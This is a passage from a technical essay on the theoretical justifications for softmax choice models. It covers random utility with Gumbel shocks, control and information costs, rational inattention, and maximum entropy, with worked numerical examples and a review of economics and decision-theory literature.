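Yellott gives a different argument. Someone chooses between coffee, tea and milk. If the table instead holds k identical servings of each drink, the probability of choosing coffee should presumably stay the same. Yellott proves that, with independent shocks from a common distribution, this holds for every k and all possible values of the drinks only if the shocks are Gumbel. The condition is weaker than IIA because it concerns only menus in which every option is duplicated the same number of times.

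However, the proof assumes that each cup has its own independent shock. If the shock is a passing taste for coffee, identical cups should share it. The extra cups then make no difference under any distribution, so the argument gives no reason to prefer the Gumbel. The argument works only if the shocks are something like separate errors in judging each cup, which is hard to reconcile with an agent that never errs.

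Researchers have assumed Gumbel noise mainly for convenience. Rawat and Rust call the assumption restrictive but note that it gives exact formulas, while normal shocks require much more computation. In psychology, *Revisiting the connection between the Luce’s choice rule and signal detection theory*, a conference abstract on memory tasks, suggests that researchers choose between softmax and its main rival more out of tradition than on the basis of theory or evidence.

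Breitmoser thinks that people debating the distribution overlook a larger assumption, which is that choice can be described by value plus independent, identically distributed shocks. Under that assumption, IIA requires the shocks to be Gumbel. Many other models satisfy IIA without having this form.

### The entropy bonus without a taste for randomness

The random utility model also gives the entropy bonus a new meaning. Shift the Gumbel shocks so that they average zero. The shock of an option that the agent actually chooses then averages more than zero, because a high shock helps an option to win. For option a, the average is

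E[ε(a) | a is chosen] = (1/β) log(1/π(a)).

At β = 1, this is 0.41 when the commuter takes the train and 2.41 when she walks, because she needs an unusually good reason to walk. Adding the options' values of 2 and 0 gives 2.41 in both cases, so on average she does equally well whichever option she takes. This equality holds only for the Gumbel distribution.

The shock of the chosen option, averaged over all the agent's choices, is Σ π(a)(1/β) log(1/π(a)). This equals (1/β)H, the entropy bonus, which measures what the agent gains from circumstances the observer can't see.

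The value of the whole menu follows from the distribution of the highest total. Before the shift, the probability that every total is below x is a product of Gumbel probabilities:

Π_a exp(−exp(−β(x − Q(a)))) = exp(−exp(−βx) Σ_a exp(βQ(a))).

The value of the best option, including its shock, also follows a Gumbel distribution, shifted by (1/β) log Σ exp(βQ(a)). If the shocks average zero, this log-sum-exp is the value the agent expects from its best option before seeing them.

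In 1987 John Rust extended the model to sequential choices. In his dynamic discrete choice model, the agent in state s sees the current shocks and picks the action with the highest Q(s,a) + ε(a). It doesn't know the shocks in the next state s′, so it values that state at its expected maximum, the log-sum-exp of the Q-values there. Putting this value into the ordinary Bellman equation gives the soft Bellman equation. The agent always picks the best action given the shocks it sees, but its choices appear to follow a softmax policy to an observer who can't see them.

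In the earlier example, an agent with β = 1 enters a room to choose between payoffs of 1 and 0. The room is worth 1.313 because the agent will learn the shocks inside and can take the lower payoff when its shock makes up for the difference. If the agent must instead choose by flipping a biased coin with the same probabilities, 73% and 27%, its choice no longer depends on the shocks and the room is worth only 0.731. An agent that valued entropy for its own sake would still value the room at 1.313.

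An assistant that chooses on the agent's behalf without seeing the shocks earns 0.731 on average if it copies the agent's softmax probabilities, and 1 if it always takes the higher payoff. Letting the agent choose earns 1.313. A random utility model can therefore justify using softmax to describe people's choices and leaving decisions to them, but it gives an artificial agent without hidden tastes no reason to randomise. Rawat and Rust likewise see no clear economic reason for people to care about the entropy of their own policies.

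Rust's model also assumes that the shocks are new at each step and, given the current state, independent of earlier ones. This assumption fails if a broken lift at the station keeps the commuter off the train for a month. An observer who relies on it will treat twenty mornings without the train as twenty separate pieces of evidence that she dislikes trains, when they all have one cause. Rawat and Rust attribute this assumption, too, to the amount of computation that anything more general would require.

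### Two fields with the same equations

Econometricians working on dynamic discrete choice and computer scientists working on inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) independently arrived at the same policy and Q-values. Rust's estimation method, the nested fixed point algorithm, has much the same structure as maximum-causal-entropy IRL. It starts with a guess at the reward parameters, solves the soft Bellman equation, calculates the probability of the observed choices, and then improves the guess.

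In 1993, Hotz and Miller found a shortcut that uses the formula for the average shock. The observed choice frequencies give an estimate of π(a|s), and therefore of the average shock behind each choice, (1/β) log(1/π(a|s)). If the reward is a weighted sum of known features, the econometrician can calculate the long-run total of each feature once and search for the weights without solving the soft Bellman equation for each candidate set. However, errors in the estimate of π(a|s) carry over into the weights.

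IRL researchers mostly use the reward to train agents, while econometricians use it to predict the effects of untried policies. Rawat and Rust cite a model of the Danish car market, which predicts that a lower tax on new cars and a higher fuel tax would benefit most citizens, raise revenue and reduce emissions.

Many rewards fit the same behaviour, so such predictions need a further assumption to choose among them. Econometricians often assume that they know the reward of one action in each state, which is just enough to determine the rest. If the assumption is wrong, the model still fits the observed choices perfectly, but its predictions for a new policy may be wrong.

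### When more cautious agents look less cautious

An observer using a random utility model must choose the scale on which to add the shocks. Apesteguia and Ballester (2018), in *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models*, show that the usual scale causes problems for measuring attitudes to risk.

Suppose people choose between 1 for sure and an even chance of 0 or 3. Let the utility of an amount x be u(x) = (1 − exp(−ax))/a, where a higher a means stronger risk aversion. Anyone with a > 0.48 prefers the safe option. Suppose choices follow a softmax over expected utilities with β = 10. At a = 2, the safe option has a utility of 0.432 and the gamble 0.249, a difference of 0.183. The odds are therefore exp(1.83), or about 6 to 1, and the person takes the safe option 86% of the time. At a = 5, the difference is 0.099 and the probability falls to 73%. At a = 20, the difference is 0.025 and the probability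 is 56%.

The more risk-averse people look less risk-averse because of how the formula scales utility. When a is large, u(1) and u(3) are both close to 1/a, so the safe option's expected utility is only about 1/(2a) higher than the risky option's. This difference shrinks towards zero as a grows, while the shocks stay the same size. An observer who sees someone take the safe option 73% of the time can't tell whether a is 5 or about 0.72.

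In the working-paper version, Apesteguia and Ballester (2015) prove that this problem arises at some level of risk aversion for any two gambles that people rank differently depending on how risk-averse they are. The result holds for any independent, identically distributed shocks and for the two utility functions economists use most. Higher payoffs can make the problem start at lower levels of risk aversion.

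Their remedy is to put the noise in the preference instead of the utility. In a random parameter model, the agent draws a new value of a around its usual one on each occasion and then maximises without error. The probability of taking the safe option is the probability that the draw exceeds 0.48, which always rises with the agent's usual a. They fitted both models to the choices of 253 experimental subjects, using a utility function with a different measure of risk aversion. Average estimated risk aversion was 0.75 under the random parameter model and 0.66 under the random utility model. The gap was wider among the most risk-averse subjects, at 1.87 against 1.46.

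The random parameter model also has a weakness, because it gives a gamble zero probability of being chosen if the alternative is better at every level of risk aversion. A single careless choice of the worse gamble would therefore refute the model, as it would refute perfect maximisation.

Other remedies keep the noise outside the preference but change the scale. The unit of a utility scale is arbitrary, so using the formula for u unchanged, with the same β for everyone, means assuming that very risk-averse people choose more randomly. The table compares four models, each with its noise set so that a person with a = 2 takes the safe option 86% of the time.

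| Where the noise enters | a = 2 | a = 5 | a = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility, as the formula gives it | 86% | 73% | 56% |
| Utility, rescaled so that u(0) = 0 and u(3) = 1 | 86% | 92% | 92% |
| The sure amount that the person finds as good as each option | 86% | 92% | 94% |
| The person's value of a | 86% | over 99% | over 99% |

Contextual logit uses the rescaling in the second row. This rescaling removes the reversal here, but Apesteguia and Ballester show that it can fail when the gambles involve more than three possible outcomes.

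Keffert and Schweizer (2024), in *Stochastic Monotonicity and Random Utility Models*, defend the approach in the third row, which measures each option in money. They prove that, under this approach and with the utility function in this example, if greater risk aversion strengthens the preference for the safer option, measured in money, it also makes choosing that option more likely. With the other standard utility function, the approach can fail badly.

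They also argue that the probability of a safe choice need not always rise with risk aversion. If a second gamble differs from the first only by a little extra risk in its best outcomes, a moderately risk-averse person clearly prefers the first. An extremely risk-averse person considers almost nothing but the worst outcome, which is the same in both, and so barely prefers either. If stronger preferences produce more consistent choices, the extremely risk-averse person should choose less consistently. This defence doesn't apply to the first row of the table, because the amount people would give up to get a sure payoff instead of a gamble does rise with their risk aversion.

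In practice, much of the problem comes from giving everyone the same β. When Keffert and Schweizer estimated a separate noise level for each person, the standard model's estimates of risk aversion mostly agreed with those of competing models. When they used a common noise level, the standard model's estimates fell in a narrow range.

### When the more frequent choice is not the preferred one

Even the direction of a preference depends on the shape of the noise. Suppose a woman cycles to work on the seven mornings in ten that are dry and drives on the three that are wet. Cycling is better by 1 on dry mornings, and driving is better by 4 on wet mornings. On average, driving is better by 0.3 × 4 − 0.7 × 1 = 0.5, so if she had to give up one of the two, she should keep the car, although she uses it less.

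Softmax rules this case out. When two shocks are independent and have the same distribution, their difference is symmetric around zero, even if each shock is skewed, as Gumbel shocks are, so the option with the higher average value is chosen more than half the time. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (*Time will tell*, 2021) point out that without an assumption like this about the noise, we can infer nothing about preferences from choices alone.

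Asymmetric noise is plausible, since random parameter models can produce it. If a person's *a* is 2 on 70% of occasions and 0 on the rest, they take the safe option in the earlier example 70% of the time, even though that option's average lead in utility, 0.7 × 0.183 − 0.3 × 0.5, is slightly negative. Bhatia and Loomes (2017), in *Noisy Preferences in Risky Choice*, show that noise in preferences combined with noise in responses can make someone whose underlying preference is to maximise expected value appear systematically risk-averse or risk-seeking.

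Alós-Ferrer and colleagues solve this by recording how long each choice takes. People generally decide faster when the difference in value is larger. If the woman drives because driving is better by 4, she should decide quickly, whereas slow decisions to drive would suggest that driving is only slightly better on those mornings.

In the working-paper version, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018) turn this into an exact test. Let p be the share of choices that go to A, and let F_A(t) and F_B(t) be the shares of A choices and B choices that take no longer than t. If

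(1 − p)F_B(t) ≤ pF_A(t) for every t,

then A's average utility is at least as high as B's. The inequality means that, whatever the time limit, the person has chosen A within it at least as often as B. Since faster choices imply larger differences, A must lead by more than any given amount at least as often as B does. Adding this up over all amounts gives A an average lead of zero or more. The cyclist fails the test, because her fastest choices are all for the car, so an observer should draw no conclusion from the seven mornings out of ten.

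An observer who believes in softmax can use the test to find which option someone prefers without losing accuracy. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that the test recovers every preference correctly when the noise is symmetric and larger differences in utility produce faster choices.

Response times can also reveal preferences between options that the person has never compared. Suppose the noise is symmetric and someone chooses cake over fruit 80% of the time. Cake's lead is then below zero in 20% of choices and, by symmetry, above twice its average in another 20%. Those are the fastest quarter of the cake choices, so the slowest of them gives the response time when the lead is exactly twice its average. If the corresponding time for cake against yoghurt is longer, cake's average lead over yoghurt is smaller, and the person prefers yoghurt to fruit. Choice frequencies alone cannot establish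 this, because the noise might be larger in one comparison than in the other.

Instead of making an assumption about noise, the method assumes that people choose faster when the options differ more in value. Independent variation in response times is not a problem, but the test can mislead if people choose one option quickly out of habit. The evidence that larger differences produce faster choices is strongest for tasks with a correct answer, such as judging which of two numbers is larger. For choices about risk and delay, the studies that Alós-Ferrer and colleagues cite estimated the differences in value with a logit model, so they relied on the kind of assumption that response times are meant to replace.

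## Entropy as a cost of control or information

The agent in a random utility model never errs. Other arguments allow for errors because choosing precisely takes effort, and the agent makes only as much effort as the decision is worth. If the effort has the right mathematical form, the best compromise between effort and reward is softmax.

### The effort of avoiding mistakes

*Probabilistic Choice as a Result of Mistakes* (Mattsson and Weibull, working paper, 2000; published under another title in 2002) describes a decision maker who must make an effort to avoid mistakes when carrying out a choice. Mattsson and Weibull subtract the disutility of this effort from expected value, and use axioms to characterise a form of the disutility that gives softmax as a special case.

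An agent that makes no effort follows a default policy p₀, which might mean pressing buttons at random. Softmax requires the effort of moving to another policy p to be proportional to the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D(p‖p₀) = Σ_a p(a) log(p(a)/p₀(a)).

No amount of effort lets the agent pick an option that the default excludes, because the divergence is then infinite. The agent maximises

Σ_a p(a)Q(a) − (1/β)D(p‖p₀),

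and the proof that softmax maximises value plus entropy carries over, with p₀(a) exp(βQ(a)) in place of exp(βQ(a)). The best policy is therefore

p(a) ∝ p₀(a) exp(βQ(a)).

If the default is uniform over n options, D(p‖p₀) equals log n − H(p). Subtracting the cost is then the same as adding the entropy bonus and subtracting (1/β) log n. The subtracted term doesn't affect the choice from a single menu, so the policy is plain softmax, but it prevents the total from exceeding the value of the best option.

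The deduction matters when choices lead to further choices. With an entropy bonus and β = 1, the room with payoffs of 1 and 0 was worth 1.313. If precision is a cost instead, the room is worth only 1.313 − log 2 = 0.620, because the agent must make an effort inside and may still choose badly. When the alternative is a sure payoff of 1, the agent then enters 41% of the time rather than 58%. The control-cost argument therefore supports the soft Bellman equation only when the deduction is the same along every path, for instance when all paths have the same number of steps and all states have the same number of actions.

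The cost formula also explains why the agent never chooses perfectly. If the agent starts from a fair coin toss and β = 1, choosing the better of two options 90% of the time costs 0.37, choosing it 99% of the time costs 0.64, and always choosing it costs 0.69. The total cost is finite, but the marginal cost of raising the probability p of choosing the better option is log(p/(1 − p)), which grows without limit as p approaches 1. If the better option is worth 1 more than the other, the agent chooses it 73% of the time, because the marginal cost there is 1.

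The exact form of the cost is the hardest premise to defend. With a uniform default, the Kullback–Leibler cost depends only on the probability of choosing each option. For someone using a keypad, directing her slips to a harmless key therefore has the same cost as directing them to a harmful one, even if the harmful key is right next to the one she wants. Fudenberg, Iijima and Strzalecki (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Revealed Perturbed Utility*, point out that Mattsson and Weibull do not derive the form of the cost from observed behaviour.

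A non-uniform default can represent habit. Suppose an office worker takes the lift 90% of the time by default, although the stairs are worth 1 more to her. At β = 1, the weights are 0.9 for the lift and 0.1 × 2.72 = 0.27 for the stairs, so she takes the stairs 23% of the time. At β = 3, she takes them 69% of the time. An observer who assumes a uniform default and β = 1 would conclude from the 23% that the lift is worth 1.20 more to her. *Online discrete optimization in social networks in the presence of Knightian uncertainty* (2013) treats the divergence as a measure of this kind of inertia, and recommends it as a penalty for convenience, because it is analytically tractable.

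### Ortega and Braun's axioms

Ortega and Braun (2010), in *An axiomatic formalization of bounded rationality based on a utility-information equivalence*, try to derive the formula from general principles. They suppose that an agent makes some events more probable than others because it finds them more desirable. The utility of an event A, given that B has happened, must satisfy three axioms:

- It is a real number, and depends only on the probability of A given B.
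- It is additive. The utility of having coffee and a croissant is the utility of the coffee plus the utility of the croissant given the coffee, up to a constant.
- It is monotonic, so a more probable event has a higher utility.

These axioms imply that utility is a multiple of log-probability, up to a constant. If an event with probability 1/2 has a utility of −1, two such independent events have a joint probability of 1/4 and a joint utility of −2, and three have 1/8 and −3. Monotonicity then determines the values in between, much as it did for the odds function ψ in Pitis's argument. Probability is therefore an exponential function of utility.

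On this reading, the axioms define utility by what the agent does. The resulting reward function, (1/β) log π, describes an agent that wants to do exactly what it does. We can't use it to predict how often an agent will miss something that is valuable for independent reasons.

Ortega and Braun (2011), in *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality*, therefore add an outside source of value. The agent starts with a default policy p₀, receives a new utility Q(a) for each option a, and incurs a cost for moving away from p₀. Ortega and Braun apply the same three axioms directly to costs in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs* (2012), reversing the order so that improbable events cost more to bring about. An event with probability p then costs −(1/β) log p, and the policy is again proportional to p₀(a) exp(βQ(a)).

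Ortega and Braun's physical motivation is a gas molecule in a box at constant temperature. Pushing the molecule into a quarter of the volume takes twice as much work as pushing it into half. In general, the work is proportional to −log p, where p is the fraction of the volume that remains. They extend the formula to a coin, a door and a train facing north or south, with a different conversion factor for each.

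The train example shows the problem with making cost depend on probability alone. Suppose a driver can see which way a train faces, and turning it costs 1. If two trains each independently face north with probability 1/2, getting both to face north costs 1 on average. If a single train is equally likely to face any of four directions, getting it to face north costs 0.75 on average. Both outcomes initially had probability 1/4, so by the first axiom they should cost the same.

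*Why does every choice come with an entropy tax?* (Ortega, 2024) represents deliberation as an event that changes the probabilities of the options. The total cost of this event equals an average of separate costs for the options plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new and old choice probabilities. Ortega then replaces the separate costs with arbitrary numbers and treats their negatives as utilities. The equality is a theorem, but it does not show that an agent must weigh value against the divergence.

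### Why thinking should cost what the formula says

The formula assigns the same penalty to any shift from 50:50 to 99:1. Deciding whether 7 is larger than 3 and deciding which of two chess moves is better can both involve this shift, but the chess problem takes far more thought. One could use a different β for each problem, but then the formula wouldn't predict how accuracy varies from problem to problem.

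Even a thought process that produces softmax need not have this cost. An agent could draw an option at random, work out its value, and accept it with probability exp(β(Q(a) − M)), where M is the highest available value, drawing again after each rejection. Its final choices would follow softmax exactly. With options worth 2, 1 and 0, it makes 2.0 draws on average at β = 1 and 2.9 at β = 3, an increase of 43%, while the divergence of its choices from the uniform default more than triples, from 0.27 to 0.89.

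Gottwald and Braun (2019), in *Bounded Rational Decision-Making from Elementary Computations That Reduce Uncertainty*, start from a weaker assumption about cost. They count any transfer of probability from a less likely option to a more likely one as a reduction in uncertainty, and require only that every such reduction has a positive cost. Many cost functions meet this requirement. To single out entropy, or the Kullback–Leibler divergence when the default isn't uniform, they also require a decision to cost the same whether the agent makes it at once or in stages.

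The table compares three costs for an agent that starts with four equally likely options and ends up certain of one. In the staged version, the agent first picks a pair and then an option from that pair.

| Cost of moving from p₀ to p | All at once | In two stages |
|---|---|---|
| Σ p log(p/p₀) | 1.39 | 0.69 + 0.69 = 1.39 |
| Σ p²/p₀ − 1 | 3 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| 2 − 2Σ √(p p₀) | 1 | 0.59 + 0.59 = 1.17 |

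Gottwald and Braun suggest that the Kullback–Leibler divergence is the part of the cost that no better search can remove, because splitting a decision never increases its cost under the class of costs they consider. The second row fits this claim, but the third is a counterexample. Without the claim, the case for the logarithm depends on additivity, which is plausible if every yes-or-no question has the same cost for the agent, and less plausible if the agent tires or if an answer at one stage helps at the next.

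### Paying for information

In the control-cost model, the agent knows what every option is worth. Christopher Sims's theory of rational inattention drops this assumption. *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* (Matějka and McKay, 2015) applies the theory to choices from a finite menu.

Their agent starts with prior beliefs about what the options may be worth, and decides in two stages. It first chooses what to find out, and can ask about anything in as much or as little detail as it likes. It then uses the answer to update its beliefs and takes the option with the highest expected value. It errs only when its information is incomplete or misleading.

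The cost of information is 1/β times the expected fall in the entropy of the agent's beliefs. This fall is the mutual information between what the agent learns and the true state of the world. Since learning something that doesn't affect the choice would be a waste, an optimal agent never pays for two different signals that lead to the same action. Its policy is

P(a | state) = P₀(a) exp(βQ(a)) / Σ_b P₀(b) exp(βQ(b)),

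where Q(a) is what option a is really worth in that state, and P₀(a) is how often the agent chooses a on average across all the states it considers possible. The formula matches the one for a default policy, but here the agent's prior beliefs and the cost of information determine P₀.

Suppose a shopper with β = 1 must pick one of two checkouts. The fast one is worth 1 and the slow one 0. If she has no idea which is faster, P₀ is 50% for each and she picks the fast one 73% of the time, as softmax predicts. If she starts out 60% sure that the left one is faster, P₀ for the left one is 72%. She then picks the left one 87% of the time when it is faster, but the right one only 52% of the time when it is faster. An observer who applied plain softmax would infer a difference in value of 1.93 when the left one is faster and 0.07 when the right one is, although the true difference is 1 both times.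 If she starts out at least 73% sure that the left one is faster, no information is worth gathering and she always goes left.

The choice rule reduces to plain softmax when nothing distinguishes the options beforehand, meaning that swapping their labels leaves the prior unchanged. P₀ is then uniform, and no other feature of the prior affects the choice probabilities in a given state. This assumption is reasonable for unmarked boxes, but not for a familiar brand next to an unknown one.

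The prior also tells the agent which options are alike. Matějka and McKay prove that an agent that knows two options have the same value treats them as one, so its behaviour escapes Debreu's objection. In their version of the example, a train is worth 0.5 for certain, while a red bus and a blue bus are each equally likely to be fast, worth 1, or slow, worth 0. The results depend on how closely the speeds of the two buses are correlated. At β = 2.5, they are:

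| Correlation between the buses | How often the train is the best option | How often the traveller takes it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (both fast or both slow) | 50% | 50% |
| 0 | 25% | 15% |
| −0.4 | 15% | Never |

In the first row, the buses are duplicates and share the 50% that a single bus would get. As the correlation falls, at least one bus is more likely to be fast. The traveller then uses her attention to find out which one, and eventually ignores the train even though it is sometimes best. The duplicates count as one option only because she knows in advance that they are the same. The theorem would not apply if she had to investigate to find this out.

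A new option can even make an old one more popular, which cannot happen in any random utility model. Suppose a family can go to the cinema, worth 0.5 in any weather, or to a waterfall, worth 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't. The chance of rain is 30%. At β = 1, checking the forecast isn't worth the effort, so they always go to the cinema. Now add a boat trip worth 5 in dry weather and −5 in rain. Checking is now worthwhile, and when they expect rain, the waterfall is better than the cinema. The waterfall's share rises from zero to about 30%, and they stop going to the cinema.

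### Why Shannon entropy?

Matějka and McKay acknowledge that their results depend crucially on measuring information by Shannon entropy. They justify this measure by imagining an agent that asks yes-or-no questions at a fixed cost each. The expected number of questions is roughly proportional to the fall in entropy. The total cost need not be proportional to the amount of information. If the marginal cost varies, the formula still holds, with 1/β equal to the marginal cost at the amount the agent acquires.

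An entropy cost depends on the probabilities of the states and not on how much the states resemble one another. It is therefore the same for finding out whether a journey takes 30 or 31 minutes as for finding out whether it takes 30 or 90, provided that the two answers are equally likely in both cases. In practice the second question is easier, because a person looking at a queue of traffic can tell 30 minutes from 90 at a glance.

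Fudenberg and colleagues approach the question from the other direction, by asking which choices are compatible with which costs. In their additive perturbed utility model, the agent maximises

Σ_a [u(a)p(a) − c(p(a))],

where u is utility and c is any strictly convex cost function that becomes infinitely steep as the probability approaches zero. The steepness guarantees that every option has some chance. With c(p) = (1/β)p log p, this is the familiar entropy bonus.

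At the maximum, c′(p(a)) = u(a) + m, where c′ is the marginal cost and m depends only on the menu. The probability of an option therefore rises with u(a) + m, where u(a) measures how good the option is and m measures how weak its competition is. The following data contradict this, although they look orderly.

| Menu | Cake | Fruit | Yoghurt |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 47.5% | 42.5% | 10% |
| Cake and yoghurt | 57.5% | – | 42.5% |
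| Fruit and yoghurt | – | 52.5% | 47.5% |

Cake in the second row has a higher probability than fruit in the third. Fruit in the first row ties with yoghurt in the second, and yoghurt in the third ties with cake in the first. Each comparison implies a relation between two sums, each consisting of a utility and a menu number. Adding the three relations gives the same utilities and menu numbers on both sides but requires one side to be larger, which is a contradiction. Acyclicity rules out such cycles of any length.

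Fudenberg and colleagues prove that if every option always has some chance and the data include all menus of two and three options, acyclicity holds exactly when some additive cost function fits the choices. Both are equivalent to a third condition, ordinal IIA, which requires only that some increasing function f of the choice probabilities satisfies

f(P(a|A)) / f(P(b|A)) = f(P(a|B)) / f(P(b|B))

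for all menus A and B that contain both options. The function f is exp(c′), so each cost function has its own version of the condition. With sufficiently varied data, ordinary IIA, where f(p) = p, holds only if the cost is entropy, up to terms that do not affect choice.

Under the cost c(p) = −log p, the odds between two options can depend on what else is on the menu. If a menu has one option worth 1 and n options worth 0, the better option is 1.62 times as likely as the other when n = 1, but only 1.10 times as likely as each of the others when n = 10. An agent that has to spread its attention over a long menu might well behave like this, but a softmax agent cannot. A quadratic cost gives sparsemax, which can assign some options zero probability because the cost isn't steep enough near zero.

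These cost functions all treat duplicates as separate options, because the cost depends only on the choice probabilities. If a car and two buses have equal utility, each is chosen with probability one third, whatever c is.

In *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention*, Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues (2017) go beyond additive costs by allowing learning about one option to make it easier to learn about another. For example, a shopper who inspects one vegetable also learns something about the freshness of the rest. They replace Shannon entropy in the rational inattention model with a family of generalised entropies, and prove that for a given prior, any additive random utility model (with standard assumptions about its shocks) has the same choice probabilities as some model in this family. Information costs can therefore lead to nested logit or Thurstone's normal noise, as well as to softmax.

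They illustrate this with five options whose values are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Under the Shannon cost, the agent picks each option 20% of the time on average and finds the best one 28% of the time. They then put three options in one nest and two in another, and use the nested logit cost. The agent picks each option in the larger nest 22% of the time and each in the smaller nest 17% of the time, although all five are equally promising beforehand. It finds the best option 36% of the time, but the comparison favours nested logit because its cost is lower for telling apart options in the same nest.

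The equivalence holds only for a fixed prior. The utilities in the matching random utility model include a term that depends on the agent's average behaviour P₀, so they change when the agent's beliefs or menu change. This lets the family on holiday break a rule that every random utility model obeys. An observer who sees choices under only one prior cannot tell whether an agent has hidden tastes or limited attention.

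### Whether IIA is derived or assumed

Under the Kullback–Leibler cost, IIA depends on how the default changes with the menu. If removing an option rescales the remaining default probabilities in proportion, p₀(a) exp(βQ(a)) is a Luce weight and IIA holds. If the default is 50% car and 50% blue bus, and adding a red bus changes it to 50% car and 25% for each bus, the car keeps its share and IIA fails. *A Maximum Entropy Model of Bounded Rational Decision-Making with Prior Beliefs and Market Feedback* therefore presents Ortega and Braun's model as a generalisation of logit that can avoid IIA. The control-cost argument thus assumes IIA twice, in the proportional default and in the choice of entropy as the cost.

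The assumption of independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) is harder to see in the axioms of Ortega and Braun. Ortega and Braun write the probability of A when the agent is limited to B as the conditional probability P(A|B). Conditioning divides the probabilities of all the remaining options by the same number, so their ratios cannot change. If B is a smaller menu, using this notation imposes IIA before any axiom is stated.

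Rational inattention comes closest to a derivation. Matějka and McKay do not assume IIA but derive it for cases where the options on every menu look alike beforehand. For other priors, they prove a weaker version: the ratio of two options' choice probabilities stays the same when only a third option's value changes and the prior stays fixed. But under the nested-logit cost, IIA fails even among options that look alike beforehand, so the derivation depends on the Shannon cost. The justification of that cost in terms of yes-or-no questions relies on the assumption that all questions are equally hard.

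## Maximum entropy, robustness and regret

Shannon entropy can also measure ignorance, and several arguments for softmax use it in that sense. An observer may want to predict a person's behaviour without assuming more than the evidence shows. An agent that is unsure what its options are worth may want a policy that does reasonably well even if its estimates are wrong. Softmax can solve both problems, but the observer's argument supports using it to predict choices, while the agent's supports using it to make them.

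### The prediction with the most entropy

In 1957 the physicist Edwin Jaynes proposed the principle of maximum entropy. Under this principle, someone with partial information should adopt the highest-entropy distribution consistent with that information.

Roboticists use a version that starts from Herbert Simon's idea of satisficing, which means settling for a good enough option instead of searching for the best. Suppose an observer knows the value Q(a) of each option, and knows that a person's average reward falls short of the best option's value, Q_max, by an amount d. To maximise entropy under these conditions, attach a Lagrange multiplier β to the condition on the average reward and another, λ, to the condition that the probabilities add up to one:

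L = −Σ p(a) log p(a) + β(Σ p(a)Q(a) − Q_max + d) + λ(Σ p(a) − 1).

Setting the derivative with respect to p(a) to zero gives

−log p(a) − 1 + βQ(a) + λ = 0,

so p(a) is proportional to exp(βQ(a)). Entropy is strictly concave, so no other distribution does as well. The shortfall d determines β. With options worth 2, 1 and 0, a shortfall of 0.425 gives β = 1 and a shortfall of 0.052 gives β = 3. Choosing uniformly has a shortfall of 1, which gives β = 0, and larger shortfalls make β negative.

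All four policies in this table earn 1.575 on average, a shortfall of 0.425. The last column uses another measure of spread, 1 − Σp², which belongs to the Tsallis family.

| Policy | Worth 2 | Worth 1 | Worth 0 | Shannon entropy | 1 − Σp² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 67% | 24% | 9% | 0.83 | 0.49 |
| Linear in value | 62% | 33% | 5% | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| ε-greedy | 72% | 14% | 14% | 0.79 | 0.45 |
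| Two best options only | 58% | 42% | 0% | 0.68 | 0.49 |

Softmax has the highest Shannon entropy, but the linear policy has the highest value of 1 − Σp². The observer therefore needs a reason to use Shannon's measure.

One reason is a counting argument that Jaynes credited to Wallis, which Gottwald and Braun (2020) present in *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution*. Suppose someone makes twelve choices among the same three options and earns 18 in total. Only four ways of dividing the choices among the options give that total.

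| Times each option is chosen (worth 2, 1, 0) | Number of possible sequences |
|---|---|
| 9, 0, 3 | 220 |
| 8, 2, 2 | 2,970 |
| 7, 4, 1 | 3,960 |
| 6, 6, 0 | 924 |

The split 7, 4, 1 can happen in the most ways. As the number of choices grows, the logarithm of the number of sequences with a given split, divided by the number of choices, approaches the Shannon entropy of that split. When there are many choices, almost all sequences with an average of 1.5 therefore have shares close to 62%, 27% and 12%, which are the softmax probabilities for that average.

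Gottwald and Braun point out that the argument implicitly assumes a uniform starting distribution, in which every sequence is equally likely before the observer learns the total. With another starting distribution p₀, the same reasoning gives p₀(a) exp(βQ(a)).

The link with satisficing is also loose, because satisficing requires every choice to be good enough, not just the average. Given options worth 0, 1 and 2, someone who accepts anything worth at least 1, and has no preference among those, would choose the options worth 1 and 2 half the time each and never take the option worth 0. Their average reward is 1.5, so an observer who knows only the average will expect them to take the worst option 12% of the time.

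### Shore and Johnson's axioms

In 1980 John Shore and Rodney Johnson defended the principle without interpreting entropy. They set four requirements for a rule that takes a prior distribution and new information about averages and returns an updated distribution.

- **Uniqueness.** The rule gives a single answer.
- **Invariance.** The answer does not depend on the coordinates. An observer who describes square tiles by area must reach the same conclusions as one who describes them by side length, provided that both start from the same prior beliefs.
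- **System independence.** If an observer has separate information about two independent systems, it makes no difference whether they update their beliefs about each system separately or about both together.
- **Subset independence.** Information about what happens within one group of outcomes leaves the relative probabilities within other groups unchanged. Learning which tea someone prefers when they drink tea should not affect beliefs about which coffee they prefer when they drink coffee.

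Shore and Johnson concluded that the rule must minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the prior, which is the same as maximising entropy when the prior is uniform. Subset independence resembles independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), but it applies to beliefs when the evidence changes rather than to choices when the menu changes.

Uffink (1995), in *Can the maximum entropy principle be explained as a consistency requirement?*, argues that such uniqueness proofs are flawed or rest on unreasonably strong assumptions. The main dispute is about system independence. Suppose an observer knows that a woman takes the train on 70% of mornings and drinks tea on 70%, but not whether the two habits are connected. Maximising Shannon entropy gives a 49% chance that she does both, as if the habits were independent, whereas maximising 1 − Σp² gives 45%.

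If the observer knew that the habits were independent, both measures would give 49%. To exclude 1 − Σp², the axiom must also apply when the observer merely has no evidence of a connection. A weaker axiom, limited to systems that the observer knows to be independent, allows a family of measures that lead to the same updates as the Tsallis entropies. Defenders of Shannon entropy replied in 2006 that one measure must serve for every system, and that this requirement leads back to Shannon's logarithmic measure.

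### A game of prediction

*Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory* (Grünwald and Dawid, 2004) gives a reason that does not depend on these axioms. An observer announces a prediction q. Nature, a player who stands for everything the observer doesn't know, then picks any behaviour P that fits the known average. The observer sees a choice x drawn from P and loses −log q(x). This log loss is small if the observer thought x likely, and grows without limit as q(x) approaches zero. The observer chooses q to minimise the worst-case expected loss.

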